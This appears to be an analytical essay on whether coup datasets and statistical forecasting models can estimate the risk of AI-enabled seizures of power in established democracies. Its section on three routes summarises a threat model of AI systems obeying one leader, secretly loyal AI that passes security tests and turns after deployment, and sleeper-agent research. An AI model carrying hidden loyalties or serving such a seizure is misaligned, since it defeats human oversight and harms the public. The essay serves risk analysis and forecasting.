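# Can historical coup data forecast AI-enabled seizures of power?

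## What a coup forecast predicts and what an AI-enabled seizure of power would be

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt to take over a government from the inside. Typically, officers surround the presidential palace, or a faction of generals and ministers detains the head of state and announces a new one. Political scientists keep lists of coup attempts since the mid-twentieth century and use them to estimate how likely a coup is in a given country in a given year. More recently, AI governance researchers have begun to worry about a related event that has never happened, in which a few people take control of a state because AI systems do the work that soldiers, police and civil servants used to do. A forecaster could start from the coup lists to estimate the probability of that event, but how much the lists help depends on what they contain.

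### What the coup datasets count

Much of the quantitative work on coups uses the list in Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which draws on fourteen earlier lists. They define a coup attempt as any illegal and overt attempt by the military, or by other elites inside the state, to remove the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 count as having failed. Powell and Thyne call the one-week threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They considered defining success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, but decided against it because coders would have to know the plotters' aims, and coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy.

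Powell and Thyne's definition excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify arrests. It also excludes attempts by rebels, crowds, foreign armies and mercenaries, though a coup with foreign backing still counts if people inside the state led it, as in Iran in 1953. Civilians qualify if they hold office, so the list includes a failed attempt in 1962 by the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia. Because the target must be the sitting executive, a president who shuts down parliament to rule alone has not attempted a coup under this definition. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such cases from their list of candidates.

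That left 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Powell and Thyne have kept updating the list. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that it held 475 attempts and 235 successes by the end of 2017, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu, 2025) takes 245 successes from it for the years up to 2024. The list now has roughly 490 attempts or a little more, about half of them successful. These counts may change. When Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they warned of larger updates that would bring "substantial revisions", so an estimate built on the list should name the version it uses.

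Forecasters turn a count into a risk by dividing it by exposure, usually measured in country-years. A country-year is one country observed for one year. The world has had a little under 160 independent states on average since 1950, which makes about 12,000 country-years, so 490 attempts come to about 4 per 100 country-years and successful coups to about 2. These figures are base rates, meaning how often an event has happened per unit of exposure. The set of past cases used to calculate a base rate is its reference class, which here is every country since 1950.

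That class is too broad for most purposes. At 4% a year, a country's chance of at least one attempt in ten years is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one in three, which is far too high for Belgium. Of the 457 attempts up to 2010, 169 took place in Africa and 12 in Europe. Forecasters therefore narrow the class or add predictors, which are measured features of a country, such as its income or a recent coup, that a model uses to estimate risk. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by students at the London School of Economics, covered 150 countries over four decades and found that rapid political and economic shifts predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone.

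The base rate also depends on how a coup is defined. Albrecht and colleagues' Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset includes only coups by officers of regular armed forces, and it counts a coup as successful only if the coup-makers hold power for ten days. Its total for 1950 to 2017 is 477, almost the same as Powell and Thyne's 475, but this is partly a coincidence, because Albrecht and colleagues removed 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which adds who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. Even with these additions, the record is mostly of military coups. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) identifies who led 474 coups since 1950 and finds that soldiers led most of them and civilians a small number.

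The *Coup d'État Project* of the Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, uses a much broader definition. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies thwarted before the plotters acted. The initiators need not hold any office, and the target may be a legislature or a court. Even without the conspiracies, 880 events remain, which puts the base rate at about 7 per 100 country-years instead of 4. The Cline Center also reviewed the cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and added 66 of them.

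For a country with almost no recorded coup attempts, these choices matter more than any statistical refinement. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted auto-coup, because President Trump tried to displace the authority of Congress, and an attempted dissident coup by organised groups in the crowd. Neither meets Powell and Thyne's definition, because Trump was the sitting executive and the crowd was not part of the state.

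### Leaders who take power from above

In a military coup, subordinates remove the leader, while in an executive takeover the leader removes the checks on their own power. Political scientists call an abrupt executive takeover a self-coup. A recent case occurred in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly.

John Chin and Joseph Wright, who helped create Colpus, wrote in Asia Times that month that they had recorded 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. With only 46 cases, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the gap is larger than that. A plausible reason for the gap is that a rebellious colonel has to bring other units over to his side, while a president already gives the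 orders and mainly needs people to keep obeying them. In Chin and Wright's data, most failures come when military and party elites defect. In Seoul, all 190 legislators present voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party, and it lasted only hours. GIGA, a German institute for area studies, reports that scholars agree a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces.

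Slower takeovers are harder to count. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, which he distinguishes from gradual takeovers. Zhu uses a narrower category, leaders who extend their terms by extra-constitutional means. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) use a broader one in *Incumbent takeovers*, which records 495 expansions of power by 279 leaders in 132 countries from 1918 to 2019. Chin and Wright leave out cases where the courts went along, such as Evo Morales's escape from presidential term limits in Bolivia in 2017. A leader who dismantles the checks one lawful step at a time will therefore be missing from every list of coups and from most lists of self-coups. Someone worried about rich democracies might think this is the most likely way for one to fail, but the coup record covers it worst.

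### Three routes to an AI-enabled seizure of power

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, a small group takes control of a state by unlawful or illegitimate means, using AI to do work that would otherwise have needed many cooperating people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes three ways this could happen. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They wrote that such AI would be far more capable than the systems of the time, and that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

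The first route is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to fire and officials to carry out decrees, and any of them may refuse. Suppose an army hurriedly buys autonomous robots during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out, and there are no soldiers left in the ranks to refuse.

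The second route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company first uses obedient AI systems to replace employees who might object. He then tells those systems to build a successor that is secretly loyal to him, and that successor builds the next generation with the same hidden loyalty. Eventually the company's AI runs military equipment that passes every security test and turns against the government after deployment.

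The third is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use them to develop weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, to plan a political campaign against constitutional safeguards, or to hack robots the army has already deployed. They might not need to capture many robots. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

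These routes overlap. A president with exclusive access to a very capable system could ask it how to get loyal machines into the army, and a company head with such access could use it to hide secret loyalties from auditors. A forecaster who estimates the probability of each route separately and adds them up will count some scenarios twice.

The best-supported claim here is that developers can plant hidden behaviour in a model. Researchers have built "sleeper agents" that conceal their goals until they have a chance to act on them. This evidence falls far short of showing that a hidden loyalty would pass down several generations of systems and survive a military's own tests. The first two routes also require governments and armies to hand critical work to AI, and Davidson and his co-authors expect developers to face real pressure to make such systems obey the law. A sceptic can accept every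 mechanism they describe and still think the conditions are unlikely to occur together.

Chin and Wright and Forethought disagree mainly about established democracies. Chin and Wright say that self-coups are rare there because of "democratic capital", the civic and social assets that build up over a long democratic history. That protection depends on people, such as officers who refuse orders and party colleagues who vote against their leader. If machines did those people's jobs, the protection would hold only as far as developers had built it into the machines. Forethought includes old democracies among the countries at risk for this reason, but gives no historical frequency because none exists.

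### Which of these events the record could contain

The table applies the published coding rules to six imagined cases.

| What happens | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center | Goldsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general uses robots loyal to him to oust the president | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| A president uses loyal robots to shut down the legislature | Does not count | Counts, as an auto-coup | Counts |
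| A president automates the civil service with loyal systems over several years, and the courts approve | Does not count | Probably does not count | Does not count |
| A company head ousts the government through secretly loyal military systems | Does not count | Counts, as a dissident coup | Does not count |
| Investigators find a planted loyalty before anyone uses it | Does not count | May count, as a conspiracy | Does not count |
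| A company with exclusive access comes to dictate policy while the elected government stays in office | Does not count | Probably does not count | Does not count |

Powell and Thyne's list, the usual source for base rates, would include one case in six. It excludes the company case because the company itself leads the takeover from outside the state. If the government had nationalised the AI project, its director would be an elite inside the state and the same act would count. It would probably also count if the company had only assisted a group of officers, by the reasoning that keeps Iran in 1953 on the list.

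The Cline Center has a category for dissident coups and names business owners among their possible leaders. But past dissidents had to recruit or hire followers, so how often they attempted coups is weak evidence of what someone who needed to do neither would do.

The general with his robots would count, but coders would enter his takeover as an ordinary coup, since none of these definitions depends on who or what did the work. The seven-day rule would also treat very different outcomes as successes. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 later held elections and barred serving soldiers from standing in them, whereas Forethought fears a ruler who no longer needs anyone's consent and might stay indefinitely.

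Coup data provide some evidence for forecasting seizures led by officers, and the lists of self-coups and takeovers provide some for those carried out by a sitting leader. There is almost no historical evidence for forecasting a seizure led by a company.

### Writing the question down

Here is a question of the kind that often comes up in conversation:

> Will AI cause a coup in a Western democracy in the near future?

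Two people could both answer "5%" and disagree about everything. One may have in mind a president who gets a chatbot to draft a martial-law decree, the other an army of robots. "Cause", "coup" and "near future" can each stretch to fit whatever happens. A usable version is longer and duller:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will a group of at most 100 people take control of the national government of at least one listed country and keep control for 90 consecutive days? The group must take control by unlawful means or by removing every lawful way to vote or rule them out of office, with AI systems doing work that would otherwise have needed at least 1,000 cooperating people. The listed countries, each listed by name, are those with 50 unbroken years of competitive national elections and an income above $25,000 a person on the opening date. A group has control if it appoints and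 dismisses the commanders of the armed forces and no court or legislature can in practice overrule it. A majority of five judges, chosen in advance, will rule on the question by the end of 2038.

Each of these numbers is debatable, like the seven-day rule, and some of them change the answer. The 50-year cut-off is one way to identify consolidated democracies, which are old and rich enough that breakdown has historically been very rare. It excludes South Korea, which was a military dictatorship until 1987. A 30-year cut-off would include South Korea and its attempted self-coup. The 90-day requirement excludes short-lived takeovers, but it also means that the definition of success no longer exactly matches Powell and Thyne's. Counting the people AI replaced is crude, but judges can check how many soldiers or officials a job used to take more easily than they can decide whether AI was "decisive".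 The two-year grace period at the end allows for secret loyalties that are discovered late.

A probability for "at least one listed country" also covers the whole list. If the list has 25 countries, ten years make 250 country-years, and a 5% answer works out to about 0.02% per country-year, roughly a hundredth of the worldwide rate of successful coups. A 5% forecast for the group is therefore very different from a 5% forecast for the United States alone.

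Two more questions are worth asking alongside this one. The first is the same question without the clause about AI, which is the only version that past cases can inform directly. The second is whether officers, the sitting leader, or people outside the state led the first such seizure. These answers are mutually exclusive, unlike Forethought's three routes, so their probabilities can be added.

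## How existing models turn past coups into probabilities

Statistical models estimate how likely an ordinary coup attempt is in each country next year, instead of using a single worldwide base rate.

### From country-years to a probability

Modellers start with a table that has one row for each country in each year. One column holds a 1 if someone attempted a coup that year and a 0 if not, and the other columns hold predictors. A country with two attempts in one year still gets a single 1. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), for example, turns the Cline Center's list of coups into about 11,000 rows for some 130 countries from 1950 to 2021.

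Modellers usually lag the predictors by a year, so Mali's row for 2012 contains its 2011 income. They do this partly because a forecaster writing in January has only last year's figures, and partly because coups change the things that are supposed to predict them. For example, Ghana's army took power in 1966, elections followed in 1969, and another coup came in 1972. A variable counting the years until the next election would predict coups very well in records like this, because some of those elections happened only because of a coup. It would do worse in a real forecast, since nobody yet knows about the elections that future coups will cause.

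Modelers drop many country-years because some of the data are missing. *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*, a technical post on Andreas Beger and Michael Ward's forecasting site, Predictive Heuristics, began with about 9,500 country-years since 1960 and could use about 6,700. The dropped country-years included about 30% of the coup attempts. Many were from newly independent states in the 1960s and 1970s, where coups were especially likely.

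The simplest way to turn a row into a probability is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p is the probability of an attempt, the x's are the country's predictors and the b's are weights. A computer finds the weights that make the recorded 1s and 0s most likely. As an invented example, let b₀ be −4.6, and let a recent coup add 1.5 and a military government add 1. A country with neither has a risk of 1%. A military government alone raises that to just under 3%, and a recent coup alone to about 4%. Both together raise it to about 11%, so each predictor's effect on the risk depends on the others.

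Beger and Ward used an ensemble that averaged the forecasts of two models. One was a lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. The other was a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random parts of the data and averages their answers. They estimated the risks of successful and failed coups separately and then combined them. Turkey had a 4% risk of a successful coup and a 6% risk of a failed one, so its risk of at least one attempt was 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or about 10%.

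*Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) lists estimated coup risks for 161 countries. Burundi ranked first at 12%. The United States ranked 103rd at 2%, well above almost all other rich democracies, because some of the models used infant mortality, which is higher there than in its peers. A 2% annual risk compounds to about 18% over ten years, which seems far too high.

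### Countries the model treats as immune

Logistic regression never gives a country a risk of exactly zero. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, instead assumed that some countries are effectively immune. They made their forecasts for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, and covered any change of leader outside a country's rules and conventions, including through coups, revolts and assassinations. They counted 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, about a third of them classic military coups.

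Their split-population model has two equations. One estimates π, the probability that a country belongs to the at-risk group, from features that change slowly, such as income. The other estimates when an event would come if the country is at risk, mostly from things that change quickly, such as protests. A computer fits both equations together, using these two expressions for how likely each country's history is:

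- Event at time t: π × f(t)
- No event by time t: (1 − π) + π × S(t)

For an at-risk country, f(t) measures how likely the event is at time t, and S(t) is the probability that it has not happened by time t. A country with no past events is either immune or at risk but yet to have one. The forecast multiplies the risk an at-risk country would face by the probability that the country in question is at risk.

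A hypothetical example shows how much a long period without events lowers a forecast. Suppose at-risk countries face a 4% chance of an event each year, other countries face none, and a country's features give it a 50% chance of being at risk. An at-risk country would have a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of going 50 years without an event. After 50 such years, the probability that this country is at risk falls from 50% to about 11.5%, and its forecast is about 0.46% a year. If its wealth had put the starting probability at 10%, the forecast would be about 0.06% a year.

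Consolidated democracies get forecasts close to zero because they are rich and have gone decades without a coup. Warning signs barely change these forecasts because the models multiply the two parts: protests that doubled the risk for an at-risk country would raise such a democracy's forecast only from 0.06% to 0.12%. That is reasonable if the country is immune to coups, but a country with a small risk, say 0.5% a year, would also usually go 50 years without one, and it is impossible to tell the two apart from the record alone.

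The way researchers label the data biases the estimates further. By convention, they label a run of years as at risk only if it ended in a coup. In *Splitting it Up*, a guide to software for these models, Beger, Hill and colleagues (2025) give the example of Canada, which had no coup between 1960 and 2000, so all 41 years are labelled immune. They acknowledge that some of these labels will prove wrong. When such a model estimates almost no risk for Canada, the estimate largely reflects how those years were labelled.

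A country can leave the immune group. Beger, Dorff and Ward wrote that Canada might be at risk in 2015 if some unanticipated disaster struck. But the forecast would change only if the disaster affected the predictors. If a new method of seizing power left income and the other predictors unchanged, the forecast would stay near zero.

The split improves estimates for the countries where coups happen. If a model pools Sweden with Mali, Sweden's decades without coups lower the estimate for Mali. So the assumption may well improve forecasts for the world as a whole while providing little information about rich democracies.

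### What the accuracy figures mean

Predictive Heuristics used random forests for its 2020 forecasts and tested the method on the years 2010 to 2019. The test included 18 coup attempts, a base rate of 1.2%, which implies about 1,500 country-years. The test forecasts scored 0.81 on AUC-ROC and 0.047 on AUC-PR, two common measures on which a perfect model would score 1.

An AUC-ROC of 0.81 means that the model gave a higher risk to the country-year with a coup attempt than to the one without in 81% of randomly chosen pairs. Guessing would score 0.5. With only 18 attempts, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9.

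The AUC-PR is about false alarms. Suppose a forecaster flags the riskiest fifth of those 1,500 country-years and catches two thirds of the attempts, which is roughly what one would expect from a model with these scores:

| | Attempt | No attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 1,194 |

Recall, the share of attempts that the forecaster flagged, is 12 out of 18, or 67%. Precision, the share of flags that were right, is 12 out of 300, or 4%. The AUC-PR is roughly the average precision as the forecaster lowers its threshold for flagging and catches more attempts. A score of 0.047 therefore means that about one flag in 21 is correct on average. Random flags would score 0.012, the base rate, so the model does almost four times better than chance, but nearly all of its flags are still wrong.

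The AUC-ROC hides this because it compares recall with the false positive rate, the share of quiet country-years that the forecaster wrongly flagged. Here that rate is 19% (288 of 1,482), which sounds tolerable. For this reason, Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, recommend the AUC-PR for rare events.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of these models because irregular changes of leader are so rare. The 2014 ensemble classified 99.2% of country-months correctly in its test period, but only 8 of the 3,772 country-months had such a change, so a model that never predicted one would have scored 99.8%. More usefully, Beger and colleagues report that their model caught about a quarter of the events, and that about half of its warnings were right if an event within six months counts as a hit.

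### Ranking countries and getting the probabilities right

None of these scores measures whether the probabilities are correct. Halving every probability would keep the countries in the same order and leave both AUCs unchanged. Checking whether events happen as often as the probabilities imply, which is called calibration, requires a separate test. Calibration matters most to someone who has to put a number on a risk.

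On 8 May 2014, Beger, Dorff and Ward delivered forecasts that placed Thailand among the countries at highest risk, with a probability of 9% over six months. The army seized power two weeks later. In the comments under Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), Beger defended the 9% as 50 times the base rate and explained that the team concentrated on the ranking because all its probabilities were so low. But he compared a six-month forecast with a one-month base rate. The six-month base rate is about 1%, which makes Thailand's forecast nine times the base rate. The model still ranked Thailand well, but one coup cannot show whether 9% was the right probability.

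These models normally produce low probabilities. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) lists the team's forecasts for the first half of 2015, and the highest was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso. As Ward and Beger explain, ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one attempt on average, so seeing no attempt in nine of them would be consistent with the forecast.

The total number of attempts a model predicts is easier to check. The 161 forecasts that Ward and Beger made for 2017 added up to about five coup attempts, which the two thought was probably too many. Their models were trained mostly on decades with five to ten attempts a year, but the average since 2001 had been two to four. If the right total was three, the forecasts were on average about 1.7 times as high as they should have been, even if they ranked the countries well.

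Checking individual probabilities takes much longer. To tell whether a forecast of 10% reflects a true risk of 10% or 5%, a forecaster would want at least a hundred such forecasts. About ten coup attempts should follow if the true risk is 10%, and about five if it is 5%. Fewer than ten countries had a forecast that high in 2017, so collecting a hundred at that rate would take more than a decade. For risks of 0.1% or less, the range that matters for consolidated democracies, the check would take longer than a lifetime.

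### Which public forecasts are still running

For several years, CoupCast was the best place to look up a current forecast. Curtis Bell developed it at One Earth Future, a non-profit. Every month, it estimated each world leader's probability of being overthrown in a coup. *Predicting Regime Change* describes how it combined a random forest with a set of regressions, trained on only about 600 positive cases. The developers fitted the regressions to data from 1950 to 1974, predicted 1975, and then moved forward a year at a time.

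CoupCast estimated a 69% chance of at least one coup attempt in Africa in 2018. The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018. Will next year be so stable?* (2018) reported that none occurred. That is weak evidence against the model, since events given a 69% chance by a well-calibrated model still fail to happen almost a third of the time.

One Earth Future's executive director came to doubt that the forecasts could have much effect on policy, and in December 2021 the organisation handed CoupCast to the University of Central Florida. CoupCast's public estimates stop in August 2021. Jonathan Powell, co-author of the Powell and Thyne coup list, now directs the project from the University of Kentucky. His team planned to relaunch it in spring 2025, but there is no sign that this happened.

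Predictive Heuristics has not updated its forecast page since 2020. The most recent public ranking is probably *Breaking point* (2025), from EIFO, Denmark's state export and investment fund. It gives each country's percentile, so an exporter can see that Chad is riskier than most places but not how likely a coup there is. EIFO's model placed most of the Sahel countries in the top quarter for risk before their recent coups.

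Human forecasters are another source of probabilities. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2025) collected forecasts from the public between April and October 2025. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, six people gave a 24% chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America by February 2026 if the United States attacked Venezuela before the end of 2025. Both the attack and a coup happened. These questions cover whole continents, so anyone who wants a current probability for one country will probably have to run a model themselves. Beger and Ward's public code and data make this easier than it sounds.

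### What these models take for granted

Anyone who uses a coup-forecasting model has to assume that the next event will be of the same kind as the events in its data. The LSE students' model missed both the 2021 assault on the US Capitol and the 2023 storming of Brazil's government buildings. The students call this a limit on the model's scope rather than a flaw, which is fair, since they built it from structural conditions such as the army's influence in government. But it also means that a low score for the United States offers little reassurance about anything except a conventional coup.

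The predictors must also keep the same relationship to coup risk. Ward and Beger included mobile phones and internet access because they suspected that both had made coups harder. Plotters used to seize the broadcasting stations and announce that they had already won. In Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan responded to the plotters by video call and urged people to resist. If future plotters could shut down the network or flood it with convincing fakes, phones might no longer protect a government, but the model would still apply the old weight. Infant mortality in the United States may be a milder case of the same problem. Across the world, infant mortality tends to go with poverty and weak government, but the American rate is probably not much of a guide to the loyalty of American officers.

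Finally, future cases have to fall within the range of past ones. Suppose a modeller adds the number of soldiers per thousand people, which Beger and Ward left out because the figures were incomplete, and a country then replaces most of its troops with machines. A random forest would treat that country like the past countries with the smallest armies, because its trees cannot separate values that lie beyond the range of the data. A logistic regression would extend its curve to army sizes that no country in the data had. Either model would produce a probability with no sign that the case was outside that range.

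## Checking whether coup models survived earlier changes in the world

The conditions for coups have changed at least twice since 1950. Coups became much rarer after the Cold War, and then a wave of them began in Africa in 2020. Either shift could have been a structural break, a change in the process that produces events, after which relationships estimated from earlier data no longer hold. Forecasters can check how well coup models predicted coups after those shifts before relying on the models during a new one.

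### Why coups became rarer

Coup attempts fell from about a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year since 2010, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* Other lists show a steeper fall. A letter from the International Republican Institute (IRI 2020), an American organisation that promotes democracy, gives 120 coup events in the 1960s and 24 in the 2010s. The number of states also grew, from about 150 in the 1970s to 195, so on the Institute for Advanced Study's figures the base rate fell from about 8 attempts per 100 country-years to a little over 2.

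The number of countries run by leaders who had come to power in a coup fell from 42 in 1976 to 21 in 2004. Poverty is one of the standard predictors of coups, but a model based on income alone would have predicted no decline. *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov, 2008) reports that average income outside the West, adjusted for inflation, was $2,474 in 1975 and $2,358 in 1995.

One explanation for the decline in coups is that the superpowers stopped sponsoring them. During the Cold War, the US government's attitude to a coup depended on who stood to gain. In 1962 President Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina and opposed one in Peru. Another explanation is that donors attached conditions to their aid. The European Union committed itself in 1991 to punishing coups, and by 1997 a US law obliged the president to suspend aid after one. Regional bodies also adopted rules against coups.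 In 2000 the Organisation of African Unity agreed to suspend governments that had seized power, and its successor, the African Union, kept the rule. The African rule came too late to start the decline, but it may have helped to sustain it.

*Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2013) is the best-known study of the aid explanation. A full draft, *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), describes the design, which measures how long countries took to hold a competitive election after each of 210 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. Elections followed within five years in about 25% of cases before 1991 and 74% afterwards.

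To find out whether Western pressure was responsible, they used the Soviet collapse as a natural experiment. It changed what Western governments demanded, for reasons that had little to do with politics in the countries where coups happen. If pressure mattered, dependence on Western aid should have sped up elections after 1991 but not before. They found that aid had no detectable effect in the earlier period, but that in the later one, going from low to very high dependence raised the yearly chance of an election from 12% to 30%. Donors also acted on their demands in the later period, when aid fell by an average of 20% after a coup, compared with no change in the earlier period.

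Their argument that this also reduced the number of coups rests on a simple model. A plotter attempts a coup if

α × V > q

where α is the probability that the coup succeeds, V is the value of success and q is the value of leaving things as they are. Failure is worth 0 and lasting power is worth 1. A successful plotter can try to rule without elections, which works with probability β, or call elections and live with the policies voters choose, which are worth m to the plotter. V is whichever of β and m is larger.

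Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, β is 0.8, m is 0.5 and q is 0.3. The coup is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is more than 0.3, so the plotter attempts it. If donors then threaten to cut off the money that pays the troops, and β falls to 0.4, calling elections after a coup becomes the better option. The coup is now worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the plotter does not attempt it. A plotter who dislikes the government more, with a q of 0.2, still attempts the coup and then holds elections. Coups become rarer, and those that remain are more likely to lead to elections. Goemans (2014) adds in *A coup for democracy?* that he and Marinov found a structural break in the number of coups after 1992.

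There is fairly strong evidence that donors changed what coup leaders did with power, but weaker evidence that they deterred coups. Deterrence should have worked best in the countries that depended most on aid, but when the 2011 draft estimates the risk of a coup directly, aid dependence has no detectable effect in either period. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Goemans and Marinov also list professional armies and rising affluence among the likely causes of the decline, although their 2008 draft had ruled out economic development. A blog article from Oxford University Press (2016) objects that such arguments overstate the link between coups and democracy, partly because elections are a poor guide to democracy. That objection matters less for forecasting the number of coups.

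### Comparing predictions with what happened

The most direct test for a break is to train a model on data up to some date, forecast the following years and compare the forecasts with what happened. The model must not use any information from after that date, including the modeller's knowledge of which predictors later turned out to work.

Suppose a model trained on data from a period with 12 coup attempts a year predicts 60 attempts over the next five years, but only 22 occur. If attempts are independent and the rate hasn't changed, the count has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7, so 22 is almost five standard deviations too low. The probability of a count that low is about 1 in 60 million. Coups do cluster, since one attempt often leads to another, but even if clustering tripled the variance, the probability would be only about 1 in 400, so the rate has almost certainly changed.

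That does not show whether the model still ranks countries correctly. The table gives two invented examples of how the same 22 attempts could have been spread across countries.

| Countries by forecast risk | Predicted | Occurred, if rankings held | Occurred, if rankings failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 36 | 13 | 5 |
| Next fifth | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Other three fifths | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 22 | 22 |

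If the rankings were still accurate, the modeller can multiply every forecast by 22/60, or 0.37, which corrects the total and leaves the order unchanged. In a logistic regression, this amounts to lowering the constant b₀ by about 1 and keeping all the other weights. If the rankings were no longer accurate, a single multiplier can't fix them, and the modeller has to find new predictors or new weights.

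The seriousness of the first outcome depends on how the forecasts are used. A foreign ministry deciding which ten embassies need an evacuation plan would hardly notice. A forecaster asked for probabilities would have given answers almost three times too high for every country, and could have learned how much to correct them only by waiting to see how many coups happened.

The success rate of coups also changes over time, so forecasts of successful coups need a separate check. Johnson (2016), in *Coups becoming rarer, but exact a high price*, reports that about 20% of attempts succeeded at the start of the millennium and more than 60% in the years before he wrote. With only a few attempts a year, some of that change is probably chance, but a forecaster who always assumed a 50% success rate would have been about 30 percentage points too high in the first period and more than 10 points too low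 in the second.

### Did the rankings survive the decline?

Beger and Ward ran this kind of test for their 2017 forecasts, reported on Predictive Heuristics. They trained their models on data up to 2006 and predicted 2007 to 2016, when attempts were rarer. Their combined forecasts had an AUC-ROC of 0.81, about the same as the component models had scored on the training years. The random forest for successful coups fell from 0.81 to 0.73, while the lasso for failed attempts rose from 0.77 to 0.84, but there were too few attempts to draw firm conclusions from either change.

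The ranking held up, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the decline had happened by 2006, and the models had already trained on about fifteen years of post-Cold War data. A harder test would end the training data in 1990.

Economists have a standard method for comparing two such periods, the Chow test. The modeller fits one regression to all the data, then separate regressions to the years before and after a chosen date, and asks whether the separate ones fit better than chance would explain. For a logistic regression the test statistic is

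2 × (L₁ + L₂ − L)

where L₁ and L₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two separate regressions, which measure how well they fit, and L is that of the pooled one. With seven weights, a value above about 14 would be surprising if nothing had changed.

The 2011 draft by Goemans and Marinov allows part of this comparison because it has separate regressions of coup risk for 1960–1990 and 1991–2001. Wealth and past coups predict risk in the same direction in both periods, and the differences in their weights could be due to chance. The weight on electoral democracy, however, changes from −0.11 to −1.74. Other things being equal, an electoral democracy had 10% lower odds of a coup than other regimes during the Cold War, and 83% lower odds afterwards.

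The gap between those weights is 1.64, with a standard error of about 0.57. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 250 comparisons. With seven weights to compare, the probability of at least one such gap by chance is closer to 3%, though this figure is approximate because many of the same countries appear in both periods. A forecaster who used the Cold War weights in the 1990s would have treated a poor new democracy and an equally poor dictatorship as almost equally risky. Plotters had apparently responded to new conditions, which is the kind of shift described by the Lucas critique from economics.

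A Chow test is valid only if the modeller picks the date before looking at the data. Otherwise the modeller could try every year and report only the strongest result. A change-point test tries every candidate year but uses a higher threshold to account for the search. For each year, it measures how much better the counts fit two averages, one before and one after, than a single average. In the worked example, 60 attempts in one five-year period and 22 in the next give a statistic of about 18. That exceeds both the threshold for a date fixed in advance, roughly 4, and the threshold after a search, roughly 9.

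Knowing when coups declined does not establish why. Goemans puts the break after 1992, which suits the aid explanation. But the 2011 draft acknowledges that American policy began to change in the 1980s, and that the Soviet collapse itself caused a burst of coups in 1991 and 1992, which would push any estimated date for the drop later. Predictive Heuristics dates the drop to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when mobile phones and the internet were spreading. Each explanation fits one of the proposed dates, so a forecaster who needs to know whether the decline will last must use other evidence to choose between them.

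Some evidence suggests that rankings can also become less accurate over time. In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues re-examined a well-known model of political instability that Goldstone and colleagues had published in 2010. Its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the years its developers had used to validate it, and was relatively poor in the more recent period. The Arab uprisings did not fully account for the drop, and models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar problems. This does not contradict Beger and Ward's result, because instability is a broader category than coups. But it does mean that accurate test forecasts in one decade are weak evidence that a model will be accurate in the next.

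### The coups of 2020 to 2023

Johnson wrote in the Financial Times in 2016 that coups had never been rarer in modern times. Between August 2020 and August 2023, soldiers took power twice in Mali, twice in Burkina Faso, and once each in Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. Myanmar's army took power in February 2021. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reports that no year from 2015 to 2020 had more than two successful coups. There were five in 2021, the most since 1999.

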